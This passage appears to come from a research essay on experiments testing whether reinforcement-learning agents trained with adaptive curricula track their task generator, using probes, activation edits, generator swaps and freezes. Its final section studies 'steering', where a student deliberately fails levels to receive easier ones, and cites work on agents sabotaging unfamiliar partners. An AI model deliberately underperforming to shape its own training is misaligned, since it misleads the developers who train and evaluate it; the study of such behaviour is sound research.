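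Probes used to check whether a language model recognises that it is being tested face a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that such probes may respond to the layout of test questions unless the layout is the same in both conditions. In maze experiments, matched levels keep the layout the same.

The following numbers are illustrative. Two generators supply equal numbers of blocks, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and the experimenter tests each probe on 1,000 blocks. The first column of results shows a student that encodes only levels, and the second shows one that may also encode something about its generator.

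| Prediction from | Levels only | Evidence for more |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, ordinary levels | 76% | 86% |
| Current observation, ordinary levels | 74% | 74% |
| Untrained network, ordinary levels | 73% | 75% |
| Hidden state, matched levels | 51% | 80% |
| Untrained network, matched levels | 50% | 58% |
| Majority vote over the five earlier levels | 89% | 89% |

In the first case, the probe's 76% accuracy is close to the baselines. A probe given only the maze in view reaches 74%, and a probe on an untrained network reaches 73%. With 1,000 test blocks, the two-point gap is about one standard error if the two probes make unrelated mistakes. When both generators present the same maze, accuracy falls to 51%, which is within one standard error of 50%. The result therefore supports only the claim that the hidden state reflects the current level, whose appearance differs between the generators.

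The last row shows that useful evidence was available. If each earlier level allows a correct guess 74% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over five levels is right 89% of the time. The first student saw this evidence but did not keep it in a form the probe could read.

In the second case, the hidden state clearly beats both baselines on ordinary levels, and most of the advantage remains on matched levels. Random weights also preserve some history, so the right comparison is the untrained network's 58% rather than 50%. Before turning to the yoked comparison, the experimenter would still need to find the same pattern in most of the eight main students and show that neither the domain-randomized students' results nor the recent actions explain it.

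Even 80% accuracy on matched levels could mean only that the student remembers the previous maze. To test this, the experimenter can make the fifth level identical in both histories, then both the fourth and fifth. If accuracy stays high when only the first three levels differ, the student has kept the information through at least two levels that contained no information about the generator.

### Testing whether the student uses the information

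*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the best precedent for testing whether an agent uses what a probe finds. It investigates whether an agent learned to plan in Sokoban, even though the agent had no built-in search procedure or model of the game. In this version of the puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

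They probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". They took the correct labels from the rest of the episode. The agent's memory has the same grid layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, so a probe could make a prediction for a square from that square's 32 numbers in a single layer. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with levels from a separate set.

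Most squares had the label "never", so the researchers used F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 1. For the agent's own movements, probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four directions. A baseline that used only the contents of the same square scored 0 on three directions and 0.23 on the fourth. This baseline was easy to beat because one square reveals very little about a route. When both kinds of probe used a 3 × 3 patch, the baseline's scores rose to between 0.33 and 0.35, and the memory probes scored about 0.87. The agent sees the whole board, so a study of generators should give its baseline the student's entire observation.

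Bush and colleagues also trained probes on an entire layer of the memory to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead. These probes barely beat the baseline, which suggests that the agent plans routes across squares rather than a timed list of actions.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the agent's memory, adding the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route and, at the first square of the long route, the direction for entering that route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates across the three layers, with random directions of similar size as a control.

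| What the edit redirects | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied greatly. Without them, we might credit the probe with changes that any disturbance might cause. Weak edits did little, while strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range and succeeded less often. Edits along the probe directions also helped the agent solve another set of levels that it normally failed. This is stronger evidence than making the agent take a detour, because random damage is less likely to improve its play.

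We can adapt this experiment to the fruit task. The experimenter starts with matched levels that follow a history favouring blue, and changes the hidden state h at the start of the sixth level:

h′ = h + αu

Here u is a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction for "the generator favours red", and α is the strength of the edit. If the experimenter rescaled the activations before fitting the probe, they must first divide each probe weight by the standard deviation of its activation to get the direction in the original units. A sensible starting value for α is the average difference along u between histories that favour red and those that favour blue, since this keeps the edit within the range of normal differences. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits during an episode, so a repeated edit is worth trying if the effect of a single one fades.

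Suppose, for example, that the student chooses red on 20% of these levels without an edit, 70% with an edit along the probe's direction, and 24% with edits of the same length along random directions. That would suggest the student uses the information. An edit towards blue, after histories that favour red, should have the opposite effect. The student should still reach its chosen fruit as efficiently as before, and the edits should barely change its behaviour on levels with only one reachable fruit. Editing along a direction for wall density is another control, because wall density is meaningful but should not affect the choice of fruit.

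The experimenter can also remove the information a probe has identified and measure how behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises this method, which is called amnesic probing. For the fruit task, the experimenter sets the hidden state's component along u to its average value on every level. If the student normally picks the correct fruit on 72% of the sixth levels, its accuracy should then fall towards 50%, while removing a random direction should make little difference.

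Probe accuracy does not reliably predict the results of these experiments. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared three language models using probes related to giving in and changing an answer. A probe that scored 0.632 was significantly better than one trained on shuffled labels, but removing its direction had no effect on behaviour. Removing the direction of a probe that scored 0.710 also had no effect, but removing the direction of one that scored 0.778 reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but these results show that a probe's statistical significance is not enough to establish that its direction affects behaviour.

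Allchin found that results differed between training runs of the same agent. In one task, the experimenter edited the activations to represent a different hidden state and checked whether the agent switched to the action that suited that state. Across five runs, the agent switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4–7% for edits in random directions. In two of the runs, the edits worked no better than random ones. An experimenter who tested a student from only one training run could therefore conclude either that such edits change the student's actions or that they don't.

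If the fruit edits work in most students, we can say that the students use information about which fruit the generator currently favours. As with the tile counts on the icy road, they may only be counting recent correct fruits, and editing one probe direction can't distinguish this from a belief about the generator. The experiment also doesn't show that the students represent the generator's objective.

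### What a failed linear probe does not rule out

The student may encode the label in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Suppose one unit is +1 or −1 depending on the room layout, and a second unit has the same sign as the first when the generator favours red and the opposite sign when it favours blue. If both layouts are equally common, a linear probe does no better than guessing, but multiplying the two units always gives the label. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real example in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure from language models more accurately than comparable linear ones.

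A failed linear probe is therefore worth following with a small non-linear one, checked with a control task. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of their non-linear probe from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy barely changed, at 97.2%, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points. A non-linear probe won't always succeed where a linear one fails. In Allchin's experiments, linear probes failed to recover the hidden state well enough in 106 tasks, and a non-linear probe still failed in 103 of them.

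The information could also be in another layer or at another moment. If a PLR student's activations became too uniform late in training, the information could be in an earlier checkpoint. Even if a probe fails within one student, that student's weights could still carry a trace of something that stayed constant throughout training.

A linear probe's failure on the main student is more informative if the same probe succeeds on the positive control and a history decoder shows that the main student had enough evidence to infer the generator's state. If a small non-linear probe also fails, the main student probably keeps little accessible information about the generator at the layers and moments tested.

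## Tests with swapped and frozen generators

Probes and edits work on the student's activations. An experimenter can also hold the student's weights fixed and change the generator. The new generator might have trained alongside another student, or it might be an early version of the student's own. The experimenter can also freeze the generator at one checkpoint, or switch generators partway through a run of levels.

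Researchers who study cooperating agents already use a similar test called cross-play, a term from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They usually train several agents with the same algorithm but different random seeds, then pair each with partners from other runs, as *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) does. An agent that does much worse with an unfamiliar partner has come to depend on something about its usual one.

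Four measurements are useful in these tests. Return shows whether the change helps or hurts the student. The value-prediction error is the student's return on a level minus the value function's prediction at the start of that level, so it is positive when the student does better than predicted. Recovery speed is the number of levels it takes for the return to get back to its earlier average. The change in hidden state is the distance between hidden states under the two generators, compared with the distance between hidden states in two runs under the same generator.

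The table gives the expected results for students with a lasting memory. Each column describes a student that encodes what the column's heading names but nothing named in the headings to its right.

| Change | Current level | Training distribution | Generator state | Generator objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student's generator | Return depends only on difficulty | Return falls on unfamiliar kinds of level | Hidden state comes to reflect the new generator's state | Forecasts assume the old generator's responses |
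| Frozen generator | No effect | No effect | Hidden state settles | Value errors appear when the usual response doesn't come |
| Early generator | Return depends only on difficulty | Return falls if the student has lost early skills | Hidden state comes to reflect the early state | Forecasts still fit, because the rule is the same |
| Switch partway | Recovery within one level | Return stays low on unfamiliar levels | Outdated choices, then gradual recovery | Forecasts assume the old rule until its responses fail to appear |

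### The own-generator advantage

Suppose students A and B each trained with their own generator, and each now plays 1,000 blocks of six levels from both generators. These are illustrative average returns on the sixth level:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Student B | 0.69 | 0.81 |

With their own generators the students average 0.815, and with each other's they average 0.695. The difference, 0.12, is the own-generator advantage.

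Averaging the drop in performance over both students removes any general difference in skill or difficulty, as long as these effects add up. If generator B's levels were harder and lowered both students' performance by 0.10, student A's performance would drop by 0.22 when it left its own generator and student B's by only 0.02, but the average drop would still be 0.12.

Biologists use the same contrast when they move plants or animals between sites to see whether populations suit their home conditions. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, simulated 100 populations that were adapted to their sites and repeatedly sampled eight of them. The contrast detected the adaptation in 80% of samples. A test that compared each population at home and away detected it in only 9%, because some sites were better for every population.

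The choice of contrast can reverse the conclusion. *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* (Bucharova, Durka and colleagues, 2017) compared local and foreign plants of six grassland species in four gardens. In garden-by-garden comparisons, local plants beat all the others in two cases, and at least one foreign type beat them in three. On average across all species and gardens, local plants grew better, with a probability of 99.9%. An experimenter with several students should therefore choose the averaged contrast before seeing the results.

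Two pairs are too few for a significance test. Four quantities (the overall average, the difference between students, the difference between generators and the own-generator advantage) fit the four scores exactly, which leaves nothing for estimating noise. With more pairs, the experimenter can calculate how often a random matching of students to generators would produce an advantage at least as large as the true matching. Two pairs allow two matchings, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.5. Five pairs allow 120 matchings and eight allow 40,320.

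### Why a swap can lower the score

Difficulty can still produce a false advantage when scores have a ceiling. Suppose generator B's levels are so easy that both students score 0.90, while on generator A's harder levels student A scores 0.80 and student B scores 0.60. The own-generator advantage is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, even though student A is just the better student. The experimenter can reduce this problem by first testing the levels on students from other runs and dropping any level that nearly all of them solve or nearly all of them fail.

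The student's return could also fall because the foreign generator's levels are unfamiliar. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports scores for 900 pairings of 30 trained agents. Pairs scored higher the more the test partner resembled the agent's training partner. To check for a similar effect with generators, the experimenter can measure how much the foreign levels differ from the student's training levels, then test the student on randomly generated levels that differ by the same amount. If the return falls equally on those, the unfamiliarity of the levels is enough to explain the drop.

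Agents that learn together can also become closely adapted to each other without either one representing the other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measures this co-adaptation as a proportional loss, (D − O)/D, where D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of pairs from different runs. In a game of laser tag on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On another map, where the players could see less of their surroundings, the loss was 71.7%. By this measure, our two students lose 0.12/0.815, or about 15%.

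The same researchers found a loss of only 0.3% when players gathered apples, a task that needs no coordination. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent runs also did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own. A swap may therefore leave the return unchanged simply because what the student has learned about the generator doesn't help with the task.

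Unlike a partner in a cooperative game, a generator that maximises regret searches for levels on which its own student does badly, while a foreign generator has searched for another student's weaknesses. This lowers the own-generator advantage and familiarity raises it, so an advantage near zero could be the two effects cancelling out. The yoked student helps to separate them because it has practised the same levels as the main student, but the generator did not choose those levels to target the yoked student's weaknesses. If the main student does worse than the yoked one on the generator's latest levels, the generator is probably exploiting weaknesses specific to the main student.

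### Matched levels and the guaranteed null

The experimenter repeats the swap with a matched sixth level to find out whether the 0.12 advantage comes from the levels themselves. If the advantage on the sixth level falls to 0.01, familiarity with the levels explains nearly all of the original advantage. With 1,000 blocks in each condition and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the returns, the standard error of the advantage is about 0.013, so 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero.

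This result doesn't rule out that the student tracks the generator's state. In the fruit task, a student might choose red after generator A's levels and blue after generator B's. If each fruit is correct on half the matched levels, the student will be right half the time after either generator's levels, so its return won't change. The experimenter should record which fruit the student chooses, as well as its return and hidden state.

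If the student's memory resets before the sixth level, the information limit implies that its behaviour on that level can't depend on which generator came before. If student A's expected return on the level is a and student B's is b, the own-generator and foreign-generator averages are both (a + b)/2, so the test must give a null result. In this case the test can reveal a leak, but it can't show what the students have learned.

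An experimenter can avoid the guaranteed null in several ways:

- Keep the student's memory through the block, so that it reaches the matched level with different histories.
- With a generator that builds the level during the episode, such as DEGen, let each generator build the first part and make the rest identical. The first part then does the job of the earlier levels.
- Compare students that trained with different generators on the same levels, though this tests only for a trace in their weights (claim 2).

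Agents with memory can learn to recognise a partner from its behaviour if training rewards this. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that were trained to do well with their own partners and badly with others. The agents learned to identify which kind of partner they had and to sabotage the game with strangers. They could tell the difference because the two kinds of game produced different observations, and making every observation equally likely in both removed the problem. Agents can identify a generator from its levels in the same way, so the final level has to match across conditions.

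### Freezing the generator, or bringing back an old one

Freezing a generator's weights doesn't always stop it from responding to the student. PAIRED's adversary takes only the level it is building as input, so once its weights are fixed, it draws levels from a fixed distribution. The teacher in *Grounded Curriculum Learning* also receives the student's performance history, so it can keep responding with frozen weights unless the experimenter freezes that input too. In PLR, the experimenter has to fix the replay probabilities rather than only the scores, because replay also depends on the time since each level was last visited.

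The freezing test runs an agent from the same checkpoint with a live generator and with a frozen copy. It works best with a generator that responds quickly, such as Terrain-CL with a separate difficulty for each robot. If a robot has learned to expect harder ground after a success and easier ground after a failure, its value function should predict a lower return after a success, before the robot has sensed the new ground. A frozen generator doesn't change the difficulty, so the actual return should be higher than predicted after successes and lower than predicted after failures. A robot without this expectation should not show this pattern.

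Pairing a late student with an early generator closely resembles a time-shift experiment in biology, in which researchers expose hosts from one time to parasites from another (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015, *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*). For example, researchers can freeze samples of bacteria and the viruses that infect them, then revive the samples later. *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution* distinguishes cases where later populations do better against the same opponent from cases where populations do best against opponents from their own time.

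For students, the first outcome would suggest a general gain in skill. The second would suggest that the student has specialised in its generator's current levels and lost some of its ability on earlier ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to test early, middle and late students, each with generators from all three stages.

Early levels aren't always easier. Mediratta and colleagues found that PAIRED's mazes became sparser as training went on, so an early generator might give a late student more walls than it is used to. The gap in time also matters. Penczykowski and colleagues review a study of water fleas and their parasites taken from layers of lake sediment. The layers were probably too far apart in time to show how quickly the fleas and parasites had adapted to each other. Testing several checkpoints at different distances in time is safer than testing one early and one late.

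The early generator should come from the student's own run in half the tests and from another run in the rest. If a late student handles both early generators equally well, its performance reflects its stage of training more than anything specific to its own generator. A similar comparison in a study of horse chestnut trees showed that viruses were best at infecting bacteria from a month or two earlier, but only bacteria from the same tree, so the viruses had not simply become more infectious in general.

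### Switching generators partway

Switching generators while keeping the student's memory intact can show whether the student is acting on outdated information. The best precedent is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which trained the robot's policy with automatic domain randomization, an adaptive curriculum that widens the range of simulated physics as the policy improves. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. After the 10th and 30th flips, they either cleared the policy's memory or changed the physics and left the memory intact.

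Without interference, the first flip took longest, and the time per flip then fell by about 1.6 seconds to roughly 4 seconds. Changing the physics or clearing the memory made the next flips slower before the policy recovered. The hand was more likely to fail after the physics changed than after the memory was cleared, probably because it kept using movements that suited the old physics. A third condition that changed the physics and cleared the memory together would have tested this explanation, since new physics might cause failures even without misleading memories.

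The researchers calculated average times only from trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the harder simulations would have dropped out of the average as the hand failed, and the average would have improved even if the policy had learned nothing. A study of generators needs the same precaution if a failure can end a block early.

In the fruit task, we can calculate how switching generators should affect performance. Suppose the red fruit is correct 80% of the time under generator A and 20% of the time under generator B. The student plays five levels from A, then six from B. The table shows how often an ideal observer would choose correctly if it assumed that the generator never changes within a block.

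| Memory at the switch | First level after it | Sixth level after it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 23% | 50% |
| Cleared | 50% | 77% |

A student that does worse with its memory than without it must have been using what it remembered. If training blocks sometimes included a switch, as in the kitchen experiments, the student should learn to discount old evidence and recover faster.

Recovery alone is weak evidence, because a student with memory may adapt to whatever levels it meets. In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with a single partner averaged 13.80 points with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained to adapt averaged 30.02. Such adaptation can hide an advantage the student has with its own generator, and it can also look like knowledge of the new one. A useful control keeps the generator the same but selects an unusual run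 of its levels that resembles the other generator's. If the student reacts just as it does to a real switch, it is responding to the recent levels.

The student must also have trained with different generators, or with one whose state varies. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Agents that met a variety of unlabelled opponents learned to cooperate with each other over 100 rounds. Agents that trained only with another learner, or received labels identifying their opponents, ended up betraying each other. The researchers conclude that the agents learned to infer who they were playing only when they needed to.

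### Freezing the generator while the student keeps learning

If the student's weights can change, freezing the generator tests how the generator affects further learning. The experimenter continues training one copy of the student with the live generator and another with a frozen one, then compares their progress. The second copy's return may rise faster and its value errors may shrink simply because it can master a fixed set of levels, so neither result shows that the student represented anything about the generator beforehand.

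Once the generator's hidden state stops varying, the student can absorb it into its weights and no longer needs to infer it. If a probe could read the state before the freeze, its accuracy on blocks from varied generators should gradually fall in the copy trained with the frozen generator but not in the copy trained with the live one. The experimenter should fit a new probe at each checkpoint, because the student might keep the information in a different form. The experimenter can then restore the live generator and measure how quickly the student relearns what it lost. If the student never encoded more than the current level, freezing and restoring the generator should have no such effect.

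In a related experiment that bears on claim 4, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponent within a game, then trained a new agent only against it. The frozen agent still adapted, because its responses depended on the history of the game and not on weight updates. The new agent learned to exploit this. It pushed the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms and took a larger share of the reward. This is behavioural evidence that an agent can learn how another one responds when both act in the same game and the reward for learning it is immediate.

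### Forcing an outcome to test for the objective

The direct test of claim 4 is to force an unusual success or failure and see how the student expects its generator to respond. The test needs generators whose objectives lead to different responses. Two of the common objectives that Matthews and colleagues describe, learnability and the negative of the student's return, do so when the student succeeds on a level it usually fails.

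Suppose a car drives on either ice or gravel and must choose its tyres before it can see the road. The right tyres help equally on both surfaces. One generator scores each surface by the car's failure rate, which amounts to maximising negative return. Another scores it by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the car's success rate on that surface. Each generator picks the next surface with probability proportional to that surface's score. So far the car has finished 1 of 10 icy roads and 3 of 10 gravel ones. The experimenter then supplies five more icy roads and either secretly adds grip so that the car finishes all of them or ensures that it finishes none. The table shows the probability that the next road is icy, for these illustrative numbers.

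| Generator's score | Before | After five failures | After five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 56% | 57% | 46% |
| Learnability | 30% | 23% | 53% |

A student that has learned to anticipate the first generator should fit ice tyres after the failures and gravel tyres after the successes, and one that has learned to anticipate the second should do the opposite. The experimenter can give both students the same recorded roads, actions and rewards, so that only their weights differ. The experimenter can also calculate each generator's response from its formula without running the generator.

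To support claim 4, the tyre choices or hidden states of the two groups of students must shift in opposite directions after a forced success, each towards its own generator's response. A change alone isn't enough, because the hidden state will reflect the success itself, and the student might also have a simple habit, such as keeping the tyres that worked last time. That habit would push both groups in the same direction. The value function provides a second check, because its forecast for the next road should change with the surface the student expects.

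The yoked students should take the same test. If they anticipate the generator's responses just as well, and their successes and failures in training often differed from the main students', then the main students' success on the test doesn't depend on having trained with a generator that responded to them.

The forced results should also be rare or absent in training. A student could learn that gravel tends to follow a success on ice without learning anything more general about the generator's objective. If it also anticipates how the generator responds to five successes in a row on a surface where it had almost always failed, it is less likely to be relying on a memorised habit. Even then, the test can't distinguish between two objectives that would lead to the same response in every case the experimenter tries.

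The prediction must come from the score the code computes. For example, a first success on a level lowers the student's true regret if the best possible return stays the same, but it can raise the maximum Monte Carlo score, which depends on the best return so far. An experimenter who used the textbook definition of regret would then mark a correct expectation as wrong.

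## Testing whether a student acts to change its future tasks

In the tyre test, the experimenter forces the failures, but a student could also cause them itself. If a generator supplies easier levels after failures, a student can fail a level it could have solved and collect more reward on the levels that follow. We call this steering.

Some real curricula would let a student get easier tasks by failing on purpose. *MAESTRO* (2025) reports one that raised the difficulty by 0.05 to 0.10 after performance improved and lowered it by about as much after performance dropped. Under other rules, failing would backfire. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common rule that rewards a task generator with one minus the student's solve rate, for tasks that the student solves sometimes but not always. A student that occasionally failed such a task on purpose would raise the generator's reward for proposing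 it. An experimenter therefore has to work out what a student would gain by failing under the generator's actual rule before testing for steering.

### Why separate episodes give no credit for failing

After an episode, a basic policy-gradient method changes the student's weights in proportion to R · ∇ log π(a), where R is the episode's return and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of weight change that makes the episode's actions, a, more likely. A deliberate failure lowers its own episode's return, so training makes it less likely. The easier level that follows raises the next episode's return, but that return reinforces only the actions taken in that episode.

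The same weights produce the actions in both episodes, so we might expect the extra reward to strengthen the habit of failing anyway. On average it doesn't. Suppose an easy level adds a bonus b to the return whatever the student does on it. The bonus contributes on average

Σ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b · ∇ Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

to the update, because the probabilities of the possible actions always sum to 1. If the bonus depends on what the student does, it strengthens whatever works on the easy level, which is usually solving it.

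*Scheming AIs* (2023) reaches the same conclusion less formally, but warns that what a researcher calls an episode may be shorter than the period over which training rewards the student for planning ahead. A coding error can cause this. If the program doesn't cut off the value function's forecast at the end of an episode, expected reward from the next level enters the current update, and failing can earn credit.

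### Which students should fail on purpose

Training can also reward planning across episodes by design. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent networks on trials of several episodes. The network kept its hidden state throughout a trial, and training maximised the total reward for the trial. In one task, the maze stayed fixed for the whole trial, so the best strategy was to explore in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. *MAGE* (2026), a version for language models, also uses a fixed task or opponent. A student can only steer its future tasks if the experimenter lets the next level depend on the last result.

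Suppose, for illustration, that a trial has three episodes. If the student solves the first level, it gets a reward of 1, and the generator then supplies two harder levels on which the student averages 0.3 each, for a total of 1.6. If it fails the first level, it gets 0 but then averages 0.9 on each of two easier levels, for a total of 1.8.

| What training rewards | Solve first | Fail first | Expected choice |
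|---|---|---|---|
| Each episode separately, memory reset | 1 | 0 | Solve |
| Each episode separately, lasting memory | 1 | 0 | Solve |
| The whole trial | 1.6 | 1.8 | Fail |
| The whole trial, later episodes discounted by 0.8 | 1.43 | 1.30 | Solve |
| Selection among students by trial total | 1.6 | 1.8 | Fail, if selection is strong enough |
| Selection among students by last episode | 0.3 | 0.9 | Fail, if selection is strong enough |

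Memory that lasts across episodes doesn't by itself give the student a reason to fail. It matters once the reward covers the whole trial, because failing can increase the total reward only in the first episode. A student that couldn't tell the first episode from the others, and failed all three, would get no reward.

The discount in the fourth row, which sets how much reward in later episodes counts, comes from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025). With a discount of g per episode, failing first is better when 0.6 × (g + g²) exceeds 1, which requires g above about 0.88. Trial length also matters, because with only one later episode, solving first would earn 1.3 and failing first 0.9.

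The last two rows describe a program that trains many students in parallel and repeatedly copies the best ones. Ordinary updates within each student still favour solving the first level, but the program compares whole students, and those that failed the first level may rank higher. The closest existing experiment tested this kind of selection.

### A game against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs that the learner's own behaviour causes. Winter snow causes a different kind of shift for a program that predicts car crashes, because the program has no effect on the weather. Adaptive curricula usually involve both kinds of shift, since random sampling also changes the levels. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models such mixtures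 mathematically.

They built a very small environment to test which training methods lead a learner to exploit this kind of shift. It is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward at the current step by 1/2 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −1/2. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so an agent that trains as intended should defect. They count an agent that mostly cooperates as failing the test. *MONA* (2025) later proposed this kind of short-sighted training as a safeguard to keep agents from learning multi-step strategies that exploit flaws in their reward.

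The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost never learned to cooperate.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the program ranks the learners by their reward at the last step and replaces the bottom 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the updates within each learner were as short-sighted as before.

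The reward table shows why selection favours cooperation. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability c also cooperated on the previous step with probability c, so its average reward per step is c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2. This average rises with c, even though each act of cooperation lowers the current reward.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate often, and a short interval gives the program more chances to copy that learner before ordinary updates teach it to defect.

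Cooperation survived even when selection took place after every step. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and the program copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the last action in its own environment was cooperation, but the original now earns −1/2. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and the program starts replacing the defectors.

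Selection may therefore work in two ways, by rewarding behaviour over a longer period and by picking up the correlation between a learner's current policy and its past actions. The researchers tested each separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient method that maximised the total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

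To test the correlation alone, they used Q-learning with no selection among learners. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Here it acted at random 10% of the time and ignored future reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the agent should defect. But an agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. The estimates can then end up almost equal, and the agent never settles on defecting.

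The three-in-five figure overstates how common the problem was. Over 30 runs, including those five, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The researchers also had to give each agent an invented memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without this starting point, every agent learned to defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that suitable starting estimates also led Q-learners playing against themselves to cooperate, but those agents valued future reward. The Q-learning result is best read as proof that short-sighted training can go wrong, and it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

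### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. The program moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. If the previous occupant cooperated with probability d and the learner cooperates with probability c, the learner's average reward is d − c/2 − 1/2. This falls as c rises, so selection favours defecting. The method needs more learners than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to an environment it has influenced until after the next selection.

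Rotation reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in most settings, and none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time. The exception was small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with 10 learners and selection after every step. This may be because learners in a small population are often copies of each other, so a cooperator is more likely to follow another cooperator.

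Rotation didn't noticeably reduce changes in users' interests in a more realistic experiment, which simulated a news service. Showing an article increased a user type's interest in that kind of article and affected how often those users came back. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Without population-based training, rotation mainly made learning worse. The copies of the service had developed different audiences, so a recommender that suited one copy could do badly in the next.

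Curriculum generators would probably diverge in the same way, because each adapts to its own student. If students rotated between generators, each student would receive levels chosen for a different student, and a drop in steering could result from poorer learning alone.

### A test with a curriculum generator

A brief search found no repeat of these experiments from 2025 or 2026, and no version with a curriculum generator. The three-episode trial can serve as such a version if the experimenter has two generators. The responsive one makes the last two levels easier after the student fails the first and harder after the student solves it. The unresponsive one can replay the difficulties recorded from another student's trials, as for a yoked student. With the unresponsive generator, solving the first level earns 1 more than failing it, whatever difficulties follow.

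*DeliveryGym* (2026) made a similar comparison to measure learning. In simulated delivery work, students with an adaptive curriculum earned 10% more than students whose curriculum stayed fixed to their initial weaknesses, and 14% more than students with randomly chosen targets. To measure steering, we would compare how often students fail the first level. These failure rates are illustrative:

| Reward covers | Responsive generator | Unresponsive generator |
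|---|---|---|
| One episode | 4% | 5% |
| The whole trial | 62% | 7% |

Making the generator responsive raises the failure rate by 55 points when the student is rewarded for the whole trial, but lowers it by 1 point when the student is rewarded for one episode. The 56-point difference is the effect we want to measure. All four groups should have a lasting memory, so that only the reward and the generator differ.

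The unresponsive generator also controls for exploration. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising reward over several episodes implicitly requires the agent to explore its task as fast as possible. A student might therefore give up reward on the first level to learn something useful for the next two. It would do this with either generator if the information is equally useful with both.

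A high failure rate could also mean that the student never learned to solve the first level, because it had little reason to practise. After training, the experimenter can move that level to the end of the trial, where failing brings no benefit. If the student fails the level at the start but solves it at the end, it has the ability. If it fails in both places, the experimenter can train a copy with reward for one episode and see how quickly it recovers.

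Another check is to delay the generator's response. *Learning to Lead* (2025) analyses agents that may misreport facts about themselves to get better treatment later, and its bound on their gain shrinks with each round of delay. In our trial, a delay of one episode leaves only one level for the student to influence. A student that failed the first level would then lose 1 and gain 0.6, so students trained with the delay should solve it.

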